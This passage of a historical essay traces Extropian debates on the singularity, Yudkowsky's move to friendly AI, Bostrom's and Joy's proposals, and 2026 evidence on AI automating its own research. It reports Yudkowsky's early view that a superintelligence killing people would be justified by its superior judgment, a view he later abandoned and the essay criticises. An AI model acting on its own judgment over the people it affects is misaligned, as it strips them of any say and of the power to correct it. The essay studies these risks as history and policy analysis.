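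Even without the invented figure, there is a serious argument for haste, because a small danger repeated every year adds up. If the Horizon carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe each year, the risk over 30 years is about 45 percent, compared with 2 percent if people get through it in one year. But rushing may also make the machine itself more dangerous. Assuming a carefully built machine would be perfectly safe, haste is still the better choice in this example, but only if a hurried machine has less than about a 44 percent chance of killing everyone. Institutions could reduce both dangers by lowering the yearly risk and making builders take care.

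Yudkowsky thought the machine's choices would be right in any case, so he did not make this comparison. He expected a superintelligence to be better than people at working out what is good, and to act on it. If it exterminated somebody, he thought, its reasons would be so compelling that the victim would agree once sufficiently enlightened. He warned that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He acknowledged that morality might depend on the observer, in which case he could be "suicidally wrong", but thought immortality and godhood might be worth the risk. He later changed his mind about nearly all of this.

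Bostrom had already argued, in his own comment, that it was a mistake to think intelligence leads a mind to any particular goal. Unless its makers made a serious error, he wrote, a superintelligence would keep the values they gave it. Its sole purpose could coherently be to turn the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build that on purpose. In a message that December, Bostrom defended putting human survival first, even if doing so were slightly immoral, simply because we want to survive. He said that asking people to engineer their own martyrdom was asking too much, and that "I would not vote for that policy". He also favored sparing the few who refused to upload, because it would require little sacrifice and human life might turn out to have great value after all.

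Members of the list also argued about who should try to speed up the change. One thought that transhumanists had a huge advantage if they started preparing together, because so many of them were scientists and programmers. Yudkowsky answered, "We ain't got no money. We ain't got no power." He thought a company like Zyvex or a laboratory at MIT might have an edge, but that having all the Extropians work together would only slow things down. The other member would not trust Zyvex or MIT with his life, and proposed a "Singularity Club" whose members would cooperate to be present when superintelligence began.

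This reply called the club the rational choice for both egoists and altruists. Outsiders would have seen it differently, since a private group preparing to be first is planning the kind of secret jump that Sandberg thought most dangerous.

### Whether anyone could foresee enough to steer

Choosing between haste, openness and better contracts makes sense only if people can tell which is likely to turn out well. Vinge had called things after the singularity "completely unknowable". Bostrom pointed out that this means nobody can know much about the world after the singularity, which is a stronger claim than that nobody does. If so, no present action is more likely than another to lead somewhere good, and there is no reason to try to steer the change. He thought it a pity that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity, because it created a mental block.

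Steering requires less knowledge than prediction does. A legislator can choose between two laws without picturing the posthuman world, given some reason to think a good outcome is more likely under one of them. Bostrom suggested that such a reason might come from the values given to superhuman minds. These minds would have the power to make the world fit their values, and their makers would have a chance to choose those values. The future might therefore have only a few tracks, each leading to the state that best satisfies some set of values, and events before the singularity would determine which track the world took.

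In August, Bostrom listed politicians and legislators in *FAQ* among those who would have to pool their insights to handle superintelligence wisely. Yudkowsky thought the time after the singularity could take care of itself. Bostrom replied in November that several paths might be open, and that human choices up to the final moments might determine which one became real. One possibility that interested him was a "singleton", though he admitted he still had no really good definition of it. It could contain many independent minds rather than one, as long as the world as a whole avoided wasteful contests such as a race to colonise space. Its goal could be to let humans and posthumans live as they liked without coercion. Described that way, a singleton is an institution more powerful than any government the Extropians had complained about.

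Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, thought "unknowable" could only mean "unpredictable", and that prediction is a matter of degree. Before the 1996 election, for example, the evidence made it very likely, though not certain, that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole. Physics also limits what any mind can do. Relativity gives strong grounds for thinking that nothing can signal faster than light, and in 1982 researchers used long-familiar quantum mechanics to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Nielsen also doubted that clever machines would necessarily want to rule, and gave the example of Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. But he was not sure that much could be said about social, political and economic institutions, which are hard enough to forecast in our own society, so his examples are strongest on questions that hardly matter to a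 legislator.

Hanson attacked Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people have language and can grasp almost anything if somebody explains it in enough detail. He added that groups understand things that no member does. He saw the usual "fog of possibilities" in the future rather than a wall across it, and he begged Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for trying to look ahead.

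Finney observed that even insects manage some prediction. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and cockroaches thrive in kitchens, though neither has any idea what a person is thinking. But those instincts evolved over many generations, as insects that lacked them died. People meeting their first superintelligence would have had no such practice. Hanson's argument has a similar gap, because a group that can understand a new mind in principle may need years to do it, while regulators have to understand it before it acts.

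Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, and said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with everything beneath it supplying extraordinarily good intuition, rather like Sullivan's chief executive. Vinge's instinct still favoured the strong claim, but he would now defend only a mild one, that progress under superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Hanson had little objection to this. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept such changes over a billion years, and that only Vinge's belief that they might take a few years was still radical.

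The milder claim leaves room for institutions to prepare, and Vinge named some symptoms they could use to judge when to do so. One was lasting technological unemployment, which he had already listed in 1993. Another was that the best research groups would stop running short of scientists and engineers. He also suggested watching how people built very large software systems. If they continued to engineer every step, he would bet on failure. If they turned to biological methods and accepted some unpredictability, in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe as animals, and the singularity was probably on its way.

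He told Hanson that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and that in a soft takeoff such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". Bostrom's argument applies at least as strongly to the hard takeoff that Vinge thought more likely, because people would then have to choose the first machine's values before it started.

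## 1998 to 2009: from waiting for the singularity to trying to steer it

On 5 April 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he was starting a separate mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity rather than discuss it. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, repeated three common complaints about the old list: it had too little to say about what to do now, nobody on it had the resources to do anything, and too many of the messages were poor. The Singularitarian list opened on 11 April. (Its charter says Sunday, March 11th, but the 11th was a Sunday in April.)

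Applicants had to offer time, brains, influence or money. Yudkowsky thought the movement had plenty of brains and little money, so he promised to relax his standards for "any random millionaire" who showed interest. A member could post an article, someone could respond, and the author could reply once. Any further argument had to move elsewhere. Nobody could announce what Singularitarians believed without a vote showing 80 percent support.

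The charter excluded ethics, except for a brief objection to a specific proposal, and the question of whether a given future was desirable. Yudkowsky then believed that a superintelligence would choose well whatever its makers intended. The exclusions made sense on that assumption, but if it was wrong, they kept members from discussing the most important question they faced.

### An institute to build it

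An Extropian who called himself Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the singularity. Yudkowsky now reserved the word for people who worked towards it. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, dated 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) asked readers to picture the last few years before the singularity, with an AI on every personal computer and programmers openly discussing how to set it off. "It'll be a madhouse," he wrote. In 1998 he had wanted to hurry through this long, dangerous transition.

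In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) had already proposed an institution for this purpose. He founded it as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The couple supplied the money, and Brian had taken part in the list's October 1997 quarrel. In a note added to the plan, Yudkowsky said the Institute had made much of the plan obsolete. The Institute might not need to start the whole AI industry he had proposed, and it no longer intended to develop its software in the open.

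Natasha Vita-More, an artist and a leading Extropian, asked whether the Institute meant to study the singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." The Institute soon became a public charity, so the tax system subsidised its attempt to cause a singularity. In 1997, Dan Clemmensen had called tax policy irrelevant to the singularity. American donors could now deduct their gifts to the Institute from their taxable income. For someone paying tax at 28 percent, a $100 gift cost $72, and the Treasury lost the other $28.

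### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky's 1998 case for haste depended on his trust that a superintelligence would work out what is good and do it. By his own later account, he also had an argument for ignoring the possibility that life had no meaning. If it had none, nothing anyone did would matter, so people should plan for the case in which it had meaning. On this view, it hardly matters who builds the machine or how carefully, provided they build it soon.

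Bostrom had already objected in 1998 that intelligence does not lead to any particular goal. A chess program that understood human ethics perfectly would still play chess unless its programmers had connected that understanding to its choice of moves. People also have a great deal to lose even if there is no objective morality, since a father who stops believing in one still cares whether his daughter lives.

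Yudkowsky gave up his position slowly. In autobiographical posts from 2008, he recalled that in 2000 he had begun working full time on how to give an AI a morality, while still defending most of his old opinions. The result was *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length proposal for designing benevolent goals. He later asked readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, which puts the break at about 2002. He rejected the idea that intelligence by itself leads to good values, and concluded that his original project might have killed everyone if it had succeeded.

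This also changed what he needed from other people. If the first superintelligence settles the outcome, a safe design that comes second is useless, so a small group can't make the world safe just by being careful. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky reported that the Institute was beginning to "evangelize" friendly AI to other projects, although its long-term purpose was still to bring about the singularity. In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, he marked giving up the technology with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. He had started to think about which research the public should back.

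In May 2004, *The SIAI Voice*, the Institute's first bulletin, announced a website called 3 Laws Unsafe (Emerson, 2004). The site would accompany the July release of the film *I, Robot* and argue that Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics would not make robots safe. Yudkowsky, who five years earlier had founded a private list that excluded ethics, was helping to run this public campaign about ethics. From 2005 the Institute concentrated on the dangers of AI.

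### A sport with teams

He remained impatient with ordinary politics. In October 2001, someone in a thread called "Posthuman Politics" asked whether younger people expected the singularity sooner. Clemmensen, who was in his fifties, was a counterexample, since he expected it sooner than Yudkowsky, who was twenty-two. Eugene Leitl observed that people who forecast 2040 or 2050 can escape embarrassment by retreating to an old people's home or a dewar, the flask in which cryonics firms store their patients.

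Yudkowsky gave a 90% probability that the singularity would arrive between 2005 and 2020, or between 2005 and 2025 if nobody organised an effort to reach it. He thought it would take a nuclear war or a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in *Dune*, to delay the singularity until 2050, and that regulation, inequality and heavily restricted capital markets would not be enough.

Yudkowsky gave no calculation, and the history of AI suggests otherwise. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and most British AI research lost its public funding for about a decade. American military funders also made deep cuts in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and none of these cuts required a war or a revolt. A worldwide industry with private customers would be much harder to stop, but Yudkowsky was forecasting for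 a field that still depended heavily on grants.

The following April, on the Extropians list, Yudkowsky quoted a ruling by the moderator of another list, which he declined to name. It was presumably SL4, the list on superintelligence that he had started in February 2000, since he added, "Okay, so I'm not fooling anyone." The moderator allowed political messages only if they had direct futuristic content. He accepted that politics could affect the singularity, but he thought people had inherited an appetite for tribal quarrels far out of proportion to the good they do. He described politics, as seen from the inside, as "a sport with teams", and said members could have a favourite team as long as they didn't cheer for it on the list.

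This is a better position than Clemmensen's, because it doesn't depend on a date or on the claim that politics makes no difference. It is also a sensible rule for a mailing list. But it doesn't cover who should deal with the legislators whose decisions affect the singularity.

### Bostrom's association and Hughes's charge

Nick Bostrom had meanwhile created the World Transhumanist Association, which took governments more seriously. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, dates it to 1997, though other accounts say 1998, when Bostrom and several dozen collaborators started writing its founding documents. The Transhumanist Declaration recommended openness to new technology over bans. It warned that losing the benefits through "ill-motivated technophobia" would be tragic, and that it would be equally tragic if a war or disaster involving advanced technology wiped out intelligent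 life. Its sixth article called for forums where people could debate what to do, and for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented".

The article doesn't describe that order, and a follower of Hayek could have signed it as easily as a social democrat. The accompanying list of questions and answers was more specific. It suggested taxing the winners and providing free services, perhaps including genetic enhancement through social security, if people found the inequality caused by new technology unacceptable. It also recommended extending the rule of law internationally, partly to protect humans from posthumans. The Extropians had mostly hoped to manage without such institutions.

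The sociologist James Hughes wanted to go further. In *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002), he told the Extropians list on 6 January 2002 that transhumanism should distance itself from its anarcho-capitalist roots and use government to make new technologies safe and widely available. The essay accused most Extropians of dismissing the dangers because they believed in the singularity, a belief he traced to the old religious hope for the end of the world. He called the singularity a "techno-Rapture" for powerless enthusiasts. He argued that it appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it needed no collective action, and that it would elevate the technical elite while most likely wiping out everybody else.

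Max More and Natasha Vita-More objected to how Hughes had portrayed the movement. He had described it as white, male, affluent and American. Vita-More listed exceptions that included herself, a woman who had once supported the Green Party, and More, her husband, who was British and not rich. Hughes had also praised a European conference for being more refined than the Extropians' email list, and More countered that any discussion in person is more refined than email.

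Yudkowsky replied that people told stories about flying long before the Wright brothers, and that those stories were no reason to expect the aeroplane to fail. He argued that critics had to show that the technical case for the singularity was wrong before they could explain belief in it as religious longing. On collective action, he asked, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" He added that people who only wanted to save themselves soon ended up on the margins because they had no interest in working with a group.

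He was right that the emotional appeal of a belief is little evidence of whether it is true, but his example of collective action is weaker, because Hughes had in mind a movement that anyone could join, while a few programmers were proposing to make the most important decision in history for everyone else. The next day, Yudkowsky called human politics "a temporary means to a transhuman end" and said that transhumans would ultimately decide how to organise themselves. But someone else has to decide what the first transhumans will be like, since they can't decide that themselves.

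Hughes replied that he had meant no insult. He distinguished believers who wait for rescue from those who think they must work hard to build a better world, and placed Yudkowsky in the second group. When he revised the essay in March, Hughes conceded that belief in the singularity was "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument" among movements of its kind. He now used religious longing to explain the idea's popularity rather than its origin. He kept the phrase "deus ex machina" and the claim about collective action.

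They also disagreed about how libertarian the Extropians still were. Some replies had given Hughes the impression that the vocal libertarians were now a minority, but Yudkowsky denied this. Max More didn't know the proportions but had noticed more people who cared less about ideological consistency than about results. A poll of list members that February and March, which Hughes cited in his revision, found that 56 percent called themselves libertarians or some kind of anarchist. On average, respondents expected the next upheaval that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" to come in 2017.

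Libertarians were a minority in the wider movement. Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, reported that 11 percent of the World Transhumanist Association's members called themselves libertarians in 2003 and 10 percent in 2005, while anarcho-capitalists fell from 4 percent to 2. Hughes suggested that the movement's broadening had encouraged More to soften the Extropian Principles, but More had announced in 1996, before the association existed, that he would drop spontaneous order from them. In June 2004, More described political and economic institutions as means to progress and said that dogmatic loyalty to any one doctrine was inappropriate.

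### More's surge and Kurzweil's river

Seven weeks after Hughes posted his essay, More made a similar complaint. In his dialogue with Ray Kurzweil, he worried about "Passive Singularitarians", people who regard the singularity as salvation that others will arrange for them. He already knew advocates of life extension who neither exercised nor ate well, because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time. Hughes wanted such people to take part in politics, whereas More wanted them to take responsibility for themselves.

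Max More still expected a surge, no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100. He thought most forecasts ignored economic, political and cultural obstacles, and that a culture attached to stability might rebel against the change. Kurzweil disagreed, writing that two world wars, the Cold War and the Great Depression had not made the "slightest dent" in the underlying trends. He compared ethical and legal obstacles to stones in a river, which flows around them.

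His basic model has two parts. The computing power a dollar buys, V, is proportional to what people know about building computers, W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Put together, these give

V′ = kV,

which is steady exponential growth. If k is 35 percent a year, computing power doubles about every two years. Kurzweil added that the doubling time had itself fallen from three years early in the twentieth century to two in the middle and one by 2002, so he expected the growth rate to grow exponentially too. Even then, computing power stays finite on every date. His mathematics therefore leads to More's surge, as Kurzweil more or less acknowledged when he said it implied "at least" that.

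The equations contain nothing about institutions, so they can't show that institutions don't matter. That conclusion rests on the historical record, which mainly covers how much computing a dollar buys. The Second World War helped that trend along, since the British government paid for the Colossus codebreaking machines and the US Army paid for ENIAC, an early general-purpose electronic computer. More, by contrast, was talking about the decades that firms took to reorganise around their computers. Both men can be right, because machines may improve on schedule while the organisations that use them fall further behind.

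### Joy's call to stop

The most famous demand for limits came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had written much of the software that ran the early internet. In the autumn of 1998 he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him argue that people would soon merge with robots, an idea Joy had thought of as science fiction. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in *Wired* that April, describes how he came to believe Kurzweil's prediction and was horrified by it.

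Joy contrasted genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear bombs needed rare materials and secret information, and chemical and biological programmes generally needed large facilities. He expected the new technologies to need only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even individuals. Unlike bombs, their products could also copy themselves, so a single escaped replicator could become billions. He also expected companies to develop these technologies for profit, without any government order. He thought computers might be a million times as powerful by 2030 as they were in 2000, which was enough for the robots that Kurzweil and Hans Moravec predicted.

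He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and, if necessary, pursuing the knowledge behind them. Governments would have to verify this through inspections on an unprecedented scale. Scientists would swear an oath like the one doctors take and report colleagues who broke it.

The qualities that frightened Joy about these technologies also make them hard to inspect, since a laboratory that could build a plague might look like one that makes vaccines. His own history of the atomic bomb is discouraging too. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put nuclear weapons work under an international agency, but it failed even though only one country had the bomb. Joy still had a good point against the optimists, because being hard to inspect doesn't make a technology any safer.

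### Whether the opposition arrived

In October 1997, Julio Vaquer had worried that some people would come to believe the Extropians' predictions and organise to stop the research by force, even if it meant a dark age. Like the people Vaquer feared, Joy had read Kurzweil and Moravec, found them convincing and drawn the opposite conclusion. But he was not the hostile outsider Vaquer had imagined, and he praised the benefits of technology at length. He wrote an article but founded no movement, and he wanted treaties and oaths, not violence.

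Joy did quote someone who had used force, Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with bombs over seventeen years. A passage in Kurzweil's book about people drifting into dependence on machines impressed Joy, who then learned that Kaczynski had written it. But Kaczynski had worked alone, and the police had arrested him in April 1996, before Vaquer wrote.

Organised opposition appeared soon afterwards, mostly concerned with biology. The House of Representatives voted to ban human cloning in July 2001 and again in February 2003, though the Senate never agreed. President Bush appointed a bioethics council under Leon Kass, a longstanding opponent of cloning. During the debate in Congress, the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that campaigns against human genetic modification, compiled *CGS Advocates for transhuman*, a guide to people on the other side. It includes Gregory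 Stock, who wrote *Metaman*, and links to Hughes's essay on transhumanist politics. In 2004 *Foreign Policy* asked eight thinkers to name the most dangerous idea in the world. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist on Kass's council, chose transhumanism, as Bostrom (2004) reported in his reply, *Transhumanism*.

These opponents used votes, committees and magazines, and few of them mentioned superintelligence. They objected to cloning and genetic enhancement because those seemed close, and many would have objected without hearing of the singularity. Vaquer's forecast therefore came true in a mild form, for a different technology. He had expected bans on particular technologies anyway, so the cloning votes are weak evidence for his larger fear. Hughes took that fear seriously, and in a later article on transhumanism and belief in the end of the world, he warned of "a growing likelihood of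 violent confrontation", since all sides thought that humanity's fate was at stake.

The Extropians responded in 2001, when Natasha Vita-More announced the Progress Action Coalition, a political group to oppose "neo-Luddites" from Bill Joy to Greenpeace. Hughes pointed out that defending research in Congress would force the Extropians to deal with party politics and to notice how much science the state paid for. *Trans-Human Expressway*, a libertarian review in *Reason* of Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg*, called the book "remarkably interesting yet wrongheaded" but agreed that the century's main political divide would be over transhumanism.

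### Changing the order

Bostrom accepted much of Joy's warning. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that a ban on a feasible technology with large commercial value would probably fail, at least while there were many independent states and little surveillance. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangers. He wanted researchers to have defences against nanotechnological weapons before many countries could build the weapons, and vaccines and sensors before anyone could design new plagues.

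An example shows why the order matters. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in 2020 and the defence against it in 2030, and each unprotected year carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. The total risk over the ten years is about 40 percent. If governments delay the danger by four years and bring the defence forward by four, only two unprotected years remain and the risk falls to about 10 percent. Doubling the speed of all research over those ten years, as an advocate of haste might prefer, would leave five unprotected years and a risk of about 23 percent. A delay of a few years can therefore reduce the risk without a permanent ban.

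Bostrom's proposal requires somebody to tell the two kinds of technology apart in advance, which is Collingridge's problem again. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had added a single gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, while trying to develop a contraceptive to control pest mice. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to the disease and some that had been vaccinated. Contraceptive research would not have been an obvious candidate for slowing down. The proposal also depends on funders and governments that can act years ahead of a threat. It therefore gives institutions a larger role than Joy's critics usually allowed, though a smaller one than Joy demanded.

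More's answer was the Proactionary Principle, which he developed in 2004 after an online conference run by the Extropy Institute. He wrote it to oppose the precautionary principle, under which regulators may restrict an activity that threatens serious harm before science has fully established the danger. More thought this ignored the harm that restrictions do. If regulators delay a good drug for three years, patients die waiting for it, but nobody investigates those deaths as they would deaths caused by a bad drug. He wanted decision-makers to rely on science rather than public fear, count the benefits lost as well as the risks avoided, keep restrictions proportionate and protect the freedom to experiment. Anyone proposing a restriction would have to justify it.

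This is sound advice for most products, because mistakes do limited damage and people learn from them. But there is no record of accidents from which to estimate the risk of a first superintelligence. If the chance that it kills everyone is one in a thousand, the expected loss with the population of 2004 is about 6.4 million lives, and even a very strict rule might be proportionate. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is about six lives, and the same rule would be absurd. The principle includes guidance on how regulators should use this probability, but no method for estimating it. Still, it is advice for people who write regulations, which makes it very different from privately produced law.

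### An end to politics

In January 2006 the Extropy Institute was an affiliate of the World Transhumanist Association, and Max More and Natasha Vita-More were honorary vice-chairs. Later that year, the Institute's board closed it, saying its mission was essentially complete. Its ideas had spread, and several people who had once planned to replace slow institutions now worked at established universities. By then Bostrom was running a research institute at Oxford, Robin Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and Tom Bell taught law.

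Others still wanted to escape politics. In April 2009 Peter Thiel, an investor who had made his first fortune with PayPal and gave money to the Singularity Institute, wrote *The Education of a Libertarian* (Thiel 2009). The essay described "a deadly race between politics and technology" that might be very close. Thiel thought politics might win, unlike Clemmensen, who had thought it too slow to matter. But he believed that in technology a single person's choices could still decide the outcome. He placed his hopes in cyberspace, outer space and floating cities, and wished success to Patri Friedman, who was planning the floating cities and is the son of David Friedman, the theorist of private law.

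The futurist Jamais Cascio called this hope a delusion. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *The "End of Politics" Delusion* (2009), he argued that politics arises whenever people with different goals have to keep dealing with one another. "It's not about partisanship, it's about power," he wrote. Even small groups have to decide how to use limited resources, and some members have more say than others, so people who leave one society to found another will still have politics. The Extropians had found this out in the early 1990s, when they tried private law on a mailing list and whoever ran the server ended up in charge.

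Thiel could answer that a floating city needn't abolish politics, only make it easier for residents to leave. If they can tow their homes to a better-run city nearby, the rulers have to treat them well. But the threat to leave works only if there is somewhere else to go, and nobody can move out of range of a badly designed superintelligence.

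## 2010 to 2026: what became of the deadlines and the institutions

By December 2026, most of the dates that members of the Extropians list had offered for the singularity had gone by. Clemmensen's 2006 went first, followed by Yudkowsky's half-serious 2008. In 2001 Yudkowsky had put the probability of a singularity by 2020 at 90 percent, or by 2025 if nobody organised an effort to reach it, and both years ended without one. Vinge's abstract had promised the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023. That looks wrong too, but the range he was prepared to defend runs to 2030, so he may still turn out to be right. (He died in March 2024.)

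Whether the singularity is late also depends on how it is defined. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, August 2026) reported that leading developers thought they had reached the singularity, which it defined as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. This definition is much easier to meet than Vinge's, which required minds greater than ours. In 1998, as Damien Sullivan told the list, engineers were already using each generation of chips to design the next, so by the Axios definition the singularity had begun before the Extropians started arguing about it.

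Clemmensen had also thought that nobody could replace a political and economic system by 2025, but 28 years was enough time for some countries to replace theirs. Nepal abolished its monarchy in 2008 and adopted a republican constitution in 2015. In December 2023 Javier Milei, an economist who calls himself an anarcho-capitalist, became president of Argentina, and in his first full year he cut national spending by more than a quarter after inflation. He hasn't abolished the state, so the boldest Extropian plan remains untried. Clemmensen's argument held up better in his own country, where nobody has amended the Constitution since 1992.

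Hal Finney's observation that forecasters always put the singularity 20 to 30 years away no longer holds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor unaided. The paper also cites a more cautious survey from August 2025, which asked whether the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave it 8 percent. Clark's date may prove no more accurate than Clemmensen's, though it can be checked sooner.

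### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Vinge expected each new kind of mind to arrive sooner than the last. Researchers can now look for early signs of this inside AI companies, where AI systems do a growing share of the work. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26 percent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. The figure appears in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's summary of a September 2026 paper by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Clark, and others. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents also rose, from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August, according to a company chart that the programmer Willison (2026) described.

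But these figures measure how much people use AI, not how much faster research goes. Suppose AI did its 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. Research would take 74 percent as long as before, making it about 35 percent faster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released on 22 September, is consistent with a modest gain. According to the card, the company's internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and the model is still far from being able to replace research scientists and engineers.

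Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but it let outsiders check it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. The system card describes METR's findings as consistent with Anthropic's own.

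One of the tasks was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to an earlier METR study reported by The Decoder, contributors had made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. By then, each further one percent took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 worth of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version. For $10,000, a human expert could have achieved about four percent. The AI agents made only small contributions, so Hanson's objection that people make the easy improvements first seems to apply to machines as well.

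Cunningham and his colleagues, most of them academic economists, have worked out how strong the feedback would need to be. They use elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms and A′ the rate at which people and machines improve it. If a 1 percent rise in A raises A′ by less than 1 percent, growth gradually slows. At exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential, as in Kurzweil's basic model. Above 1 percent, growth keeps accelerating even if nobody adds researchers or computers. Yudkowsky's 1996 model, where the rate of improvement rises with the square of speed, has an elasticity of 2. For ordinary industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have estimated elasticities well below 1.

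AI differs from ordinary industries because its product can do research. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and the models then help to find better algorithms. To estimate whether this loop is strong enough, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability)

The product must be greater than 1. They take the return to research as about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate the last number at 6.5. The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research at least about 15 percent more productive.

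The actual productivity gain per point seems to be lower than 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported being about four times as productive with a more recent model. Even if all of that gain were real, it would be only 9 percent a point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15 percent a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

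The authors call this a rough calculation. Engineers probably overestimate their gains, and engineering is only part of research, so the true figure may be well under 9 percent, though the authors think it has been rising. The threshold is also uncertain. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so total effort may now be growing much faster than the model assumes. If effort were growing ninefold a year instead of threefold, and algorithms were improving no faster than before, the return to research would be half as large and the threshold would double to about 30 percent.

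A loop strong enough to keep accelerating still needn't produce Vinge's singularity. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, studied how long the loop takes to get from one generation of AI to the next. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can become infinite on a definite date only if this time rapidly approaches zero. Otherwise growth can be faster than exponential and still be finite. If a new generation arrived every year, with the first twice as capable as its predecessor, the next four times, the next eight times and so on, capability would grow by a factor of 32,768 in five years and would still be finite on every date. That would be a surge in More's sense, although a more extreme one than he described.

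The September paper expresses more worry than the economists do, though it relies on much of the same evidence. Its authors point out that only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI systems, and that companies could add the equivalent of millions more by copying AI researchers. They think this might compress years of progress into months. According to a Korean news report, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협* (정, 2026), they also thought that within two years AI could take over most research projects that now last months. But a million copied researchers would have to share the same computers for their experiments. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the authors accept that hardware limits, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion.

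The economists think a runaway probably hasn't begun. The September paper considers whether governments should prepare for one, which they should if the chance is even moderate, so both could be right. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see the use of AI for research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

This part of the dispute does go back to the 1990s. Cunningham and his colleagues trace the popularity of the term "recursive self-improvement", and plausibly its origin, to Yudkowsky, who was extending Good's argument. They also list an article by Hanson on the economics of the singularity as relevant earlier work.

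### How fast law moved

Legal scholars call the widening gap between technology and law the pacing problem. The term became well known through *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a collection that the law professor Gary Marchant edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Marchant divided the problem into two parts: many laws assume that technology stands still, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them are getting slower. As an example of the first, a 1986 American law let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old from a provider without a warrant. Storage was then so expensive that anyone who left a message on a server for six months had probably abandoned it, but people now keep their emails for decades.

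Ogburn measured how long the law took to catch up after one large change. The pacing problem is worse, because the law may never catch up if the technology keeps accelerating while legislatures slow down. The European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious law on the subject so far, is a good case to measure:

| Date | Event | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
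| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the member states agree on a text | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses take effect | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for most high-risk uses | 79 |
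| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 87 |

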